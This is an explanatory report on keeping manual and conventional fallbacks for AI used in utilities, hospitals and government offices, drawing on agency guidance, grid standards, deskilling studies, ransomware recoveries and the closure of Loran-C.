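On 3 December 2025, the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from five other countries. The guidance sorts a plant's computers into levels. Sensors at the bottom measure pressure, voltage or flow. Above them, local controllers, some of which now run small predictive models, adjust individual machines. Operators direct the process from supervisory screens, and the business offices are at the top. Most AI near the machinery is predictive. Language models are mainly used in the offices, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

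Energy and water companies in Britain use AI to forecast demand and detect anomalies, according to the trade body techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*. For the United States, OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* also lists real-time load management and, more recently, groups of AI agents that help operators make decisions.

The last column of the table gives the likely fallback for each kind of work.

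| Use | What the AI does | What can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts how much power or water customers will need | Figures from similar days, with an operator's corrections |
| Fault detection | Picks out readings that suggest a machine is failing | Fixed alarm limits and inspection rounds |
| Operator advice | Recommends settings, which a person accepts or rejects | Written procedures and the operator's own judgement |
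| Direct control | Changes the settings itself | Conventional controllers, or people at the valves and breakers |

AI that controls equipment directly needs a fallback that starts automatically, like the simple controller in an aircraft, because a bad command to a valve takes effect at once, while a bad forecast may do no harm for hours. Most plants had conventional controllers before they had AI, so they may already have such a fallback if engineers left the old controller connected.

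### What the cyber agencies ask for

The agencies ask operators to make sure every process using AI can "revert to traditional automation or manual" control. Operators should also set "thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", such as when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety.

An operator has to know how the AI fails before choosing a threshold. CISA and its partners say it is vital to understand the states in which a system gives unreliable results, and to compare its false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a water company has 2,000 pumps, and 10 of them will fail in the next month. A model that catches nine of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the healthy pumps will raise about 40 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five will be real. Crews who get used to false alarms may ignore the real ones, and by then the company may have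 stopped its inspection rounds.

Safety and emergency procedures should explain "how to bypass or replace an AI system". Utilities have to plan for this when they buy equipment, because some products now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. A utility can do little if it discovers during an emergency that the AI in its pump controller can't be switched off. The agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can run on the premises without the supplier's cloud, and to specify in the contract when the operator can switch off the AI features.

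The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. They also want operators to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. Someone who only monitors the system may therefore react too late, which is a reason to have conventional limits on pressure or voltage that act automatically.

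AI may also be least reliable in emergencies, when operators most need help. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes the next. It proposes four modes of human oversight, matched to how complex and risky a task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. An operator could reasonably let a model schedule maintenance with little supervision but stop using it once a blackout begins to spread.

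The agencies also warn that heavy reliance on AI "may cause OT [operational technology] personnel to lose manual skills". They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or the sound of the machine. They also say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains their training. But approving an AI's recommendations is probably less useful practice than working out the settings, so a plant that wants its staff to be able to run it manually should sometimes have them do so.

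The document ends with the statement that "All actions taken under this document are voluntary". It also sets no time limit for returning to manual control and no minimum amount of practice, so a utility could claim to follow it without being able to run its pumps by hand.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

In December 2015, attackers broke into the computer networks of several Ukrainian electricity distributors and used the companies' own remote controls to open breakers, cutting off customers' power. Crews then went to the substations and restored it by hand.

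The attack did not involve AI, but the same recovery method would also apply if an AI controller had sent the commands. Staff could not rely on the control software, so they bypassed it and operated the equipment on site. This required breakers that could be operated locally and people who could reach them and knew which ones to close and in what order, since closing a breaker onto a damaged line can injure a worker or wreck equipment.

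The older equipment helped because engineers had designed it for people to operate on site, and remote control was a later addition. When remote control failed, manual operation was still possible and staff still knew how to do it. Neither advantage came from planning for a cyberattack, and a company can lose both through ordinary modernisation, for example by buying switchgear that responds only to software or by not replacing field crews who retire.

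Newer grids also have many more devices to visit. If each crew works through its share of the sites one after another, the time needed is roughly

(number of sites ÷ number of crews) × time per site

Suppose a distributor needs 45 minutes per site, including the drive.

| Sites to visit | Crews | Time until the last site is restored |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 40 | 4 | 7 hours 30 minutes |
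| 400 | 8 | 37 hours 30 minutes |
| 400 | 4 | 75 hours |

If a company halves its crews while automating ten times as many sites, manual recovery takes twenty times as long, even if every device can still be operated by hand. Some tasks cannot be done by hand at all. A grid with thousands of rooftop solar panels and batteries may depend on software to coordinate them, because crews could not visit each one every time a cloud passed.

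Continuing to run a grid by hand takes far more people than restoring it once. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a site around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. Staffing 40 substations this way would take 168 people, while the eight crews in the example might have 16 people in total. The company could leave most substations unattended and send crews only when something needed switching, but it would then learn of new faults late, perhaps from customers' calls. A plan for manual control therefore has to cover both restoring power and operating the grid until the company has cleaned and tested its computers.

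The Ukrainian case is also an easier case than silent degradation, because everyone could see that the power was off. If an AI model gradually recommended worse settings for a transformer, the power would stay on while the equipment wore out.

### A back-up control centre within two hours

North American grid operators follow a more precise rule, EOP-008, for losing a control centre, the room from which staff monitor and direct the high-voltage grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) accepted an early version in its *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2011). The rule covers organisations that oversee the reliability of a whole region, run transmission lines or balance generation with demand. The order does not list local distributors, the kind of company that the attackers hit in Ukraine.

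A later version, *EOP-008-2*, comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards. It requires an operator to have its back-up control centre fully working within two hours of losing the main one. The operator's plan must also cover what staff will do in the meantime, when there may be no centre fully in charge.

The back-up needs tools that show staff the state of the grid, as well as data links, voice communications, power supplies and security. The plan must set out who has the authority to approve the move. Many fallbacks are weak on this point, and staff could spend the first hour of a two-hour limit looking for a manager who can approve the switch. Unlike the AI guidance, the standard is also enforceable. FERC lists it among the rules that it or NERC may enforce.

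The standard, which was not written with AI failures in mind, requires operators to keep the back-up centre's functions consistent with those of the main centre. This makes sense after a fire, because staff arrive to find familiar tools. But if both centres use the same faulty AI forecasting model, staff can meet the two-hour limit and still have the same bad forecasts. Operators could avoid this by keeping a simple non-AI forecast at both sites and practising with it during drills.

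### Running for months without outside connections

EOP-008 limits how long the switch-over can take, while CI Fortify, guidance from the Australian and US cyber agencies, is mainly about how long an operator can keep running afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asked operators to be able to cut their vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reported that a revised version in July 2026 kept that target.

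CISA launched its own CI Fortify initiative on 5 May 2026 to prepare for a conflict in which attackers target control systems while communications are failing, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). Its planning period is weeks to months, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, which is less exact than Australia's. Operators should expect to manage without vendor help or reliable telephone and internet service, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. CISA has begun trial assessments of whether individual operators can do this.

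The two agencies and their partners published joint technical advice on 28 July. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) starts with the minimum set of systems needed to deliver the service. Operators then identify customers who cannot do without it, such as military sites and other lifeline services, and set a target for supplying them in megawatts or millions of gallons a day. This is a minimum service in the sense used for the benefits office, but engineers can measure it.

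The operator then finds all connections to the vital systems and prepares to cut them in stages. In one example, a fictitious transmission company first blocks access by remote workers, then remote access from inside its own buildings. The third step separates the control systems from the office networks. The fourth cuts the less important links to other control systems, and the last isolates the vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step, so it can respond to a growing threat without immediately giving up all its normal ways of working.

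Although the advice is about cyberattacks, following it would also cut a utility off from much of its AI. If the control room reached a model in a supplier's cloud through the office network, it would lose access by the third step. Isolation drills are therefore a good test of whether the utility can manage without that model. A model on the plant's own computers could keep running, but nobody outside could update it. If isolation began in April, a demand model might have no new weather forecasts to use during the July heat. The operator would then need the simpler forecasting method even though the model had not failed.

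According to the advice, isolation will force staff to use manual processes and interrupt automatic communication with other utilities. The control systems may also depend on office computers for easily overlooked functions, such as checking passwords or setting clocks. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may miss a shared dependency. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan in case the network that holds the electronic copy is down.

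Maintaining manual control for three months is much harder than for two hours, for reasons that have little to do with computers. The agencies expect operators to compete for repair specialists, fuel and chemicals during a crisis. A waterworks that can run its pumps by hand will still have to stop treating water when its chlorine runs out, so it needs larger stocks or a delivery agreement that will hold when every neighbouring utility also needs chlorine.

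The agencies accept that complete isolation may not be practical for operators with widely scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. They advise these operators to strengthen the boundaries around whatever has to stay connected. The advice often uses "must", but according to its disclaimer this means best practice, and operators should check their legal duties separately.

### The case for acting before AI spreads further

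Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that utilities began linking their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They argue that the same thing is happening with AI and that the stakes are higher. A failed model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while a failed control system at a utility could leave people without power or water.

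They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. Data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. This could make it difficult to recover from a blackout. If a grid operator relied on a cloud model to plan how to restore power, and the blackout had stopped the data centre running that model, the operator would have to restore power before it could use the model. Back-up generators at the data centre would help until their fuel ran out, but a restoration plan that works without the model avoids the problem.

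Pendleton and colleagues recommend that governments and companies adopt established technology resilience practices now, before it becomes "prohibitively costly to reverse course or fix problems". They think current investment in AI is strong enough to absorb the extra cost. They also expect AI to replace more human work over time, which would give people fewer chances to step in.

The argument about cost is plausible, but stronger for some parts of a fallback than for others. A utility can buy hand controls again, but lost expertise is harder to replace because new operators learn from experienced ones. If the last people who ran a plant manually have retired, the utility may have nobody to teach their successors. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Price (2026) raises the same concern for society as a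 whole, warning that if employers assume permanent automation is close, training and careers in essential work could collapse and leave too few people to do it.

Keeping existing hand controls and conventional automation in working order usually costs a utility less than rebuilding them, and it leaves the utility free to decide later. The utility has much better reason to hold off on building elaborate new back-ups for every AI trial, since it may abandon the AI system, or standard products may make resilience cheaper in a few years. Before a new AI system replaces the old controls, it makes sense to ask what will take over if the AI fails.

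Other recent proposals would help utilities assess their risks. techUK wants the British government and regulators to map where infrastructure operators use AI and who is responsible for it. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests of the systems that AI relies on, to check that one failure does not spread. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. The coalition wants operational resilience to become a central aim of US AI security policy, mainly because attackers are using AI to find and exploit weaknesses in control systems faster than defenders can respond.

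### Utilities with few staff

A small utility may be unable to do much of this. A town waterworks with three operators may need AI that spots leaks and failing pumps just to keep up, and the money for a full manual fallback might have to come from pipe repairs. *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure* (Hauptman, 2025) treats AI as a way to relieve staff shortages. On this view, requiring every utility to be able to run by hand could make service worse on ordinary days to protect against a rare emergency.

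The staffing numbers support part of the objection. To keep one person on duty around the clock, three operators would each have to work 56 hours a week, which leaves no allowance for illness or other work. They might manage that for a week or two, but probably not for the three months in the Australian target. Neighbouring utilities could share a pool of trained operators, but in a regional emergency they might all need the same people at once.

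But whether the town needs someone there at all hours depends on its equipment. Suppose customers use 50,000 litres an hour, the pump delivers 150,000, and a storage tank holds a million. An operator who starts the pump in the morning and stops it eight hours later will have pumped the day's supply of 1.2 million litres. The tank will be full when the operator goes home and will still hold 200,000 litres the next morning. Covering that shift every day takes 56 hours a week, or fewer than 19 for each of the three operators.

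If a heatwave raised demand by half, the pump would have to run for twelve hours a day, which the three could still cover. This is possible because the tank stores water pumped during their shifts until customers need it. The tank does not help with a treatment process that needs constant adjustment. An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from moment to moment, and its only slack comes from its batteries and reservoirs.

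Small utilities can also take some of the cheaper steps in the CI Fortify advice. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance*, written for water companies, suggests listing every connection to the control systems, including vendors' remote access, and keeping a printed isolation plan. Three people can do this over several afternoons, and they would learn whether the pumps can run without the AI supplier's connection.

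A float switch would help the town more at night than a rota it cannot staff. It starts the pump when the water in the tank falls to a set level and stops it when the tank is full. It cannot predict tomorrow's demand or delay pumping until electricity is cheaper, as an AI model might, so the town would pay more for power while using it. If the tank already has a float switch, the town needs to make sure the AI installer does not remove it. The operators can then turn the AI off for one day a month and check that the tank still fills.

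## Hospitals and government offices that rely on people as the fallback

A simple device such as a float switch can't read a scan or judge a letter about an illness, so hospitals and government offices mostly rely on their staff to take over when a model fails. This works only if there are enough staff and they can still do the job. AI can undermine both conditions, because people who work with a model get less practice without it, and managers who trust the model may employ fewer people.

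### Doctors who worked without AI after using it

Most of the direct evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, doctors did examinations with or without the tool depending on the date.

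The team compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the tool arrived. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had used AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. In the later unaided examinations, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent, a fall of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). Detection fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

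The study compared two periods, and AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall in detection. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which would be expected if their earlier results had been unusually good by chance. The review *Augmentation or erosion* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

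The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those patients, better than the 22.4 percent without AI in the same months but no better than the 28.4 percent before the tool arrived. In randomised trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points, so if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI-assisted rate should have been above 28.4 percent. Something else may have lowered both rates, although doctors who had become less attentive might also do worse with the tool switched on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already lost some skill. In a reply to letters about the study, they described it as hypothesis-generating.

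Two later studies found no loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI and in 27.2 percent after they stopped. But their results are also statistically compatible with a fall to about 23 percent, which would be nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but the rise almost disappeared after the team adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

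Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline between 2021 and 2023. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill.

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the team measured them again, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result would be the better guide to the first days of an outage, when doctors have only just lost the AI, and the Norwegian result to an outage that lasts for months.

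An experiment on reading, which is closer to office work, also found that people did worse soon after losing their AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 85 people an AI assistant for reading-comprehension problems and then took it away. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, this group solved 76 percent, compared with 89 percent for 83 people who had never had the assistant. The group that lost the assistant also skipped more problems. Three problems are too few to show whether they would have recovered with an hour's practice, and some may have been less willing to make the effort.

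### Nurses who followed wrong predictions

People are also supposed to notice when a model is going wrong, which is a different skill from doing its work. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients' vital signs, laboratory results and other details, and rated from 0 to 10 how worried they were that each patient would need emergency care. Sometimes they had no AI help, and sometimes they saw the AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both.

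Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60 percent, but that performance fell by more than 100 percent when the AI was most wrong. Participants did well if they rated emergency patients as more worrying than stable ones. If performance means the gap between those two ratings, a fall of more than 100 percent would mean that they were more worried about the stable patients.

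The data that contradicted the AI were on the screen throughout. The AI's notes, which could have alerted participants to a wrong prediction, had very little effect. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". Most participants were undergraduates, and experienced nurses might resist a bad prediction better. Participants also assessed invented cases, so they could not see a patient whose appearance might have made them doubt the screen.

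This makes silent degradation hard for reviewers to catch. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first tends to look for reasons to accept it, and a long run of correct answers makes careful checking seem pointless. Managers may then misread the reviewers' results. Suppose staff at the benefits office review all 10,000 of the model's daily decisions. The model missorts 1 percent of them, and the reviewers catch 60 of those 100 errors. A year later the model missorts 5 percent, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch only 12 percent of the 500 errors, which is again 60.

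| | First year | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the model missorts each day | 100 | 500 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60 percent | 12 percent |
| Corrections each day | 60 | 60 |
| Errors that get through each day | 40 | 440 |

A manager who watches the number of corrections will see no change, while eleven times as many errors reach claimants. To avoid this, some staff should sort a random sample of claims before they see the model's answers. The office can also add a few deliberately missorted claims to the reviewers' work and count how many they catch, as long as somebody corrects any they miss before the errors affect a claimant.

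### When staff cuts remove the fallback

On 21 October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He blamed cutbacks in resources and contract support. In his account, the department lost people first and AI tools are to fill the gap; he did not say that it had made the cuts because of AI. The department is still left with fewer people who could take over from the tools.

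Rojas would let AI agents work without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the department had good risk management, an analysis of its networks, a separate protected zone and continuous monitoring. These controls limit the damage a faulty agent can do, but they don't provide anyone to do its work once the department has switched it off. At the same conference, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

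An organisation that cuts staff because its AI works well saves money every month, but the staff shortage appears only when the model fails. The size of the shortage depends on how much of the work the AI does. A State Department official told the conference that its chatbot saves employees about two hours a week on average. Across 1,000 employees, that is 2,000 hours a week, or 50 full-time jobs. If the department cut those 50 jobs and then lost the chatbot, the other 950 employees could cover the work with about two hours of overtime each a week.

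The benefits office has far less room for cuts because its model does most of the sorting. Suppose 60 sorters work on an ordinary day and each can sort 25 claims by hand, which gives the 1,500 a day assumed earlier. At minimum, the office must sort the 1,200 urgent claims a day that a rule-based program picks out.

| Sorters at work | Claims each sorts in a day | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
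| 60 | 25 | 1,500 | 300 to spare |
| 48 | 25 | 1,200 | Just enough |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | Just enough |
| 48 | 20 | 960 | 240 urgent claims left over each day |

The office could still just provide the minimum service if it cut a fifth of its 60 sorters, or if lack of practice slowed all 60 by a fifth. If both happened, it would fall short on the first day. Even with only one of these losses, it would soon fall short, because more claims become urgent as people wait.

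The same cuts make a failure harder to detect, because the sorters also check the model's answers. A manager should therefore work out how many trained staff the minimum service needs, allowing for illness and holidays, and keep at least that many so that the continuity plan doesn't rely on people who have left.

### A hospital without its computers

Hospitals have more experience than most offices with suddenly having to work by hand, mainly because of cyberattacks. On 13 October 2021, ransomware (malicious software that locks computers until the owner pays) shut down every system at Hillel Yaffe Medical Center, an Israeli hospital with 546 beds and about 3,000 employees. *When all computers shut down* (Abbou, Kessel and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff did not know which patients were on their wards or who had appointments that day.

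Doctors wrote their orders by hand. Staff labelled blood samples by hand and carried them to the laboratory, which ran only critical tests and telephoned the results. A few days later the laboratory began printing results, which staff delivered on foot. Radiologists worked from smartphone photographs of scans. Two midwives checked each newborn's handwritten label. Because the blood bank had lost its records of patients' blood types, doctors gave as few transfusions as possible.

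The hospital also reduced its workload. It stopped all procedures that were not life-saving until engineers had confirmed that its ventilators, monitors and operating rooms were undamaged. Ambulances took patients with mild or moderate injuries elsewhere. Managers had senior doctors decide who needed a test or a bed, since experienced doctors can more safely judge when a patient can do without one.

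Recovery took eight weeks. The laboratory system came back in the first week after the attack, the scan archive in the second and the patient records in the fourth. The table compares average weekly activity over those eight weeks with the same weeks in 2019. The researchers chose 2019 to avoid the first year of the Covid pandemic.

| Weekly average | 2019 | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency room admissions | 2,480 | 2,084 |
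| Operations | 243 | 143 |
| Share of beds occupied | 83 percent | 64 percent |
| Outpatient scans | 2,526 | 2,014 |
| Heart catheterisations | 27 | 28 |
| Births | 86 | 79 |

The hospital did about 800 fewer operations over the eight weeks, though other hospitals took on some of the missed ones. Heart catheterisations and births, which are hard to postpone, did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The hospital therefore kept up something close to a minimum service, although it had to work out much of it during the crisis. Other things also changed between 2019 and 2021, so the attack may not explain every difference.

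A ransomware attack can also disrupt care at neighbouring hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* covers a different attack, in San Diego County. In emergency departments near the affected hospitals, the median wait for a room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the median time spent there by patients who needed admission rose from 614 to 822 minutes. The combined time these departments spent turning ambulances away rose from 27 to 47 hours a day.

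Losing an AI model would usually be less disruptive than the ransomware attack on Hillel Yaffe hospital, because patient records, laboratories and telephones would still work. But a ransomware attack often hits one organisation, while the withdrawal of a widely used model could affect every hospital in a region on the same day. Hospitals would then have little room to take one another's patients.

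Counts of patients treated do not show who was harmed. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) identified 316 kinds of harm or risk to patients, 132 of them from 59 published studies and the rest from Reddit posts. People with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries were at risk because even short delays in treatment can harm them. People with cancer or diabetes were also at risk because their care depends on digital systems and they can get worse quickly. This second group is easier to overlook in a continuity plan, since a cancer patient whose radiotherapy machine has stopped may not appear to need urgent care. The list can help a hospital decide whom to treat first, but it does not show how often each harm occurs.

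After the computers returned, staff at Hillel Yaffe scanned the paper records into patients' electronic files. Nurses and doctors interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* described copying paper notes into the computer after their shifts. The benefits office would also have to catch up on data entry. If entering one hand-sorted claim takes two minutes, each day of sorting 1,500 claims by hand adds 50 hours of typing, which staff would have to do while clearing the backlog.

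### Practising without AI

Doctors who worry about losing skills often propose regular sessions with the AI switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend such sessions in routine work or simulation, and advise hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI. They think doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may be using their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if the hospital lets its staff lose the skills they would need without the tool.

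Nobody has shown that AI-free sessions preserve skill, and the Polish results are discouraging. Nearly half the examinations in the second period were done without AI, yet the detection rate in those examinations fell. If AI use caused the fall, switching the AI off every other day did not prevent it. Longer breaks might work better if Pedersen and colleagues are right that the effect fades.

Practising without AI on real patients may also harm them. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection for doctors of all skill levels. A doctor who does 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switches the AI off for one day in ten would do about 100 without it. If AI adds eight percentage points to detection, as in the randomised trials, about eight fewer patients a year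 would have an adenoma found.

Suppose too that this practice fully prevents a six-point loss of skill. Outages would still have to cover about 133 examinations, or 33 working days, every year before doctors found as many extra adenomas during them as they missed on AI-free days. Other studies of routine care have found no benefit from AI, in which case patients would lose nothing on AI-free days. But where the tool clearly helps, doctors would do better to practise on recorded examinations, or to inspect each section of bowel themselves before turning the AI on.

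An office can practise more easily, because staff can sort a claim by hand without delaying or changing the model's decision. The daily check of 100 random claims described earlier takes four people a full day at 25 claims each. If staff do it without seeing the model's answers and the office rotates the job among all 60 sorters, each will get a day of unaided work every three weeks. This takes about 8,000 hours a year, or roughly 7 percent of the sorters' time. The office needs the check anyway to detect silent degradation, so the practice adds almost no extra work.

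### Drills, reserve staff and simpler procedures

Sorting a few claims by hand does not prepare an office to run without its model. Hillel Yaffe needed two or three days to produce a full set of standard forms for admissions, procedures and discharge letters. A drill would have shown that forms were missing, and staff could have printed them in advance. One full-day drill a quarter for the 60 sorters would take 1,920 hours a year. The model can keep sorting in the background on those days so the drill does not leave 8,500 claims unsorted.

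Drills should also measure how hard people have to work, because staff may manage a pace for one day that they could not keep up for eight weeks. Any office could copy the method in *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* (Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms, 2019), in which staff at three Swedish emergency departments rated their workload from 1 to 6 before, during and after a 96-hour records outage.

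Reserve staff could help with longer outages. If the benefits office kept ten former sorters on call and paid each for five days of practice a year (400 hours in total), it could sort up to 250 more claims a day. The sorters would need working passwords and up-to-date knowledge of the rules. Like utilities that share a pool of operators, the office should also check that its reserve staff have not promised the same days to another agency.

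Simpler procedures may add more capacity than extra staff, because they let each person handle more cases. During an outage, the benefits office could stop separating routine claims from incomplete ones and decide only whether each claim is urgent. If this raised each sorter's output from 25 claims a day to 40, the same 60 people could assess 2,400 a day. The office would need to test the shorter procedure first, in case staff usually notice urgent claims during the step it leaves out.

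A simple program can also replace some of the paper. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its main system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff used one small program to look up records and another to issue orders. They issued 22 orders, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds each to carry out. The hospital scheduled the shutdown for 2 a.m. to 3.30 a.m. and warned every department beforehand, so the trial does not show how well the programs would work in an unexpected failure on a busy morning. But the hospital had to do the upgrade anyway, and it let staff practise on real orders at the quietest time of the day.

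## Closing the US ground-radio back-up to satellite navigation

Drills and reserve staff cost money every year, but the failure they guard against may not happen for decades, so a budget office will eventually ask whether to keep paying for them. The US government faced this question over Loran-C, a network of ground radio stations that let ships and aircraft find their position without satellites. It closed the network in 2010 to save about $36 million a year. In 2018, Congress called for a new ground-based system to do part of the same job. The case is useful here, although it did not involve AI, because official documents give figures for both the fallback's upkeep and the losses it might have prevented.

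### How Loran-C worked

Engineers developed Loran during the Second World War, and the Loran-C version dates from 1957. By 2010 the Coast Guard ran 18 stations in the contiguous United States and six in Alaska, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Record of Decision (ROD)* (2010). Groups of stations sent precisely timed pulses, and a receiver measured the small differences between the pulses' arrival times.

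Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If one station's pulse reaches a ship 100 microseconds before another's, after allowing for the known gap between transmissions, the ship must be 30 km closer to the first station. All the places where this is true form a curve on the chart. A second pair of stations gives another curve, and the ship is where the two cross.

The pulses could also synchronize clocks. Phone networks, power grids and stock exchanges need clocks at distant sites to agree very closely, and many of them get the time from Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites.

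Loran-C was much less accurate than GPS. The U.S. Coast Guard advertised an accuracy of a quarter of a nautical mile, or about 460 metres. That was accurate enough to keep a ship clear of a coast but not to guide it through a narrow channel.

### Why it would fail at different times from GPS

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are very faint when they reach the ground. A small transmitter nearby can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them to give a false position (spoofing). Loran-C stations were far closer to their users and transmitted at up to 4,000 kilowatts at peak, according to TV Technology. An attacker would have needed much larger equipment to overpower their signals.

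A severe solar storm could disrupt GPS and other countries' navigation satellites together, but most ground transmitters would escape its direct effects. Europe's Galileo satellites are therefore a poor replacement for GPS in a solar storm, although they are a good one if only GPS develops a fault. Ground stations are vulnerable to things like bad weather and sabotage, and attackers may find it easier to blow up a tower than to jam a signal.

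Ground-radio back-ups can have a hidden dependence on GPS. Their stations need very accurate clocks, and if engineers set those clocks by GPS, a long GPS outage will eventually affect the stations too. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Britain Launches Secure Satellite Timing System to Guard Critical Services* that Britain is now planning eLoran, an enhanced version of the ground-radio system, and has commissioned a separate satellite link to carry time from its national laboratory to the transmitter without using navigation satellites.

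### The decision to close it

The White House proposed the closure in its budget for 2010. The Office of Management and Budget's *Terminations, Reductions, and Savings* (2009) called Loran-C obsolete and estimated that closing it would save $36 million in 2010 and $190 million over five years. The office argued that GPS had replaced the network and that only a small group of long-time users remained. It also said that Loran-C in its current state could not serve as a back-up to GPS, and that the government could still build a national back-up later. The document does not estimate how likely a GPS outage was or what one would cost.

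The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had endorsed Loran-C as a back-up to GPS only a year before cutting the system's funding (Nextgov, *Obama proposes terminating system that backs up GPS*, 2009). A Senate committee wanted to spend $37 million a year for two years to run the network and upgrade it to eLoran (Nextgov, *Unlike Obama, Senate Likes GPS Backup*, 2009). The government had already spent $160 million over ten years to partly modernise the stations (Inside GNSS, *USCG Publishes Loran-C Termination; DHS Says Not Needed for GPS Backup*).

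The two sides disagreed partly because officials assessed the old Loran-C, while its supporters valued the eLoran system it could become. The $160 million already spent was not in itself a reason to continue, but the modernised stations would have made eLoran cheaper to finish. The Coast Guard had also considered running the stations without staff, or handing them to another agency to convert.

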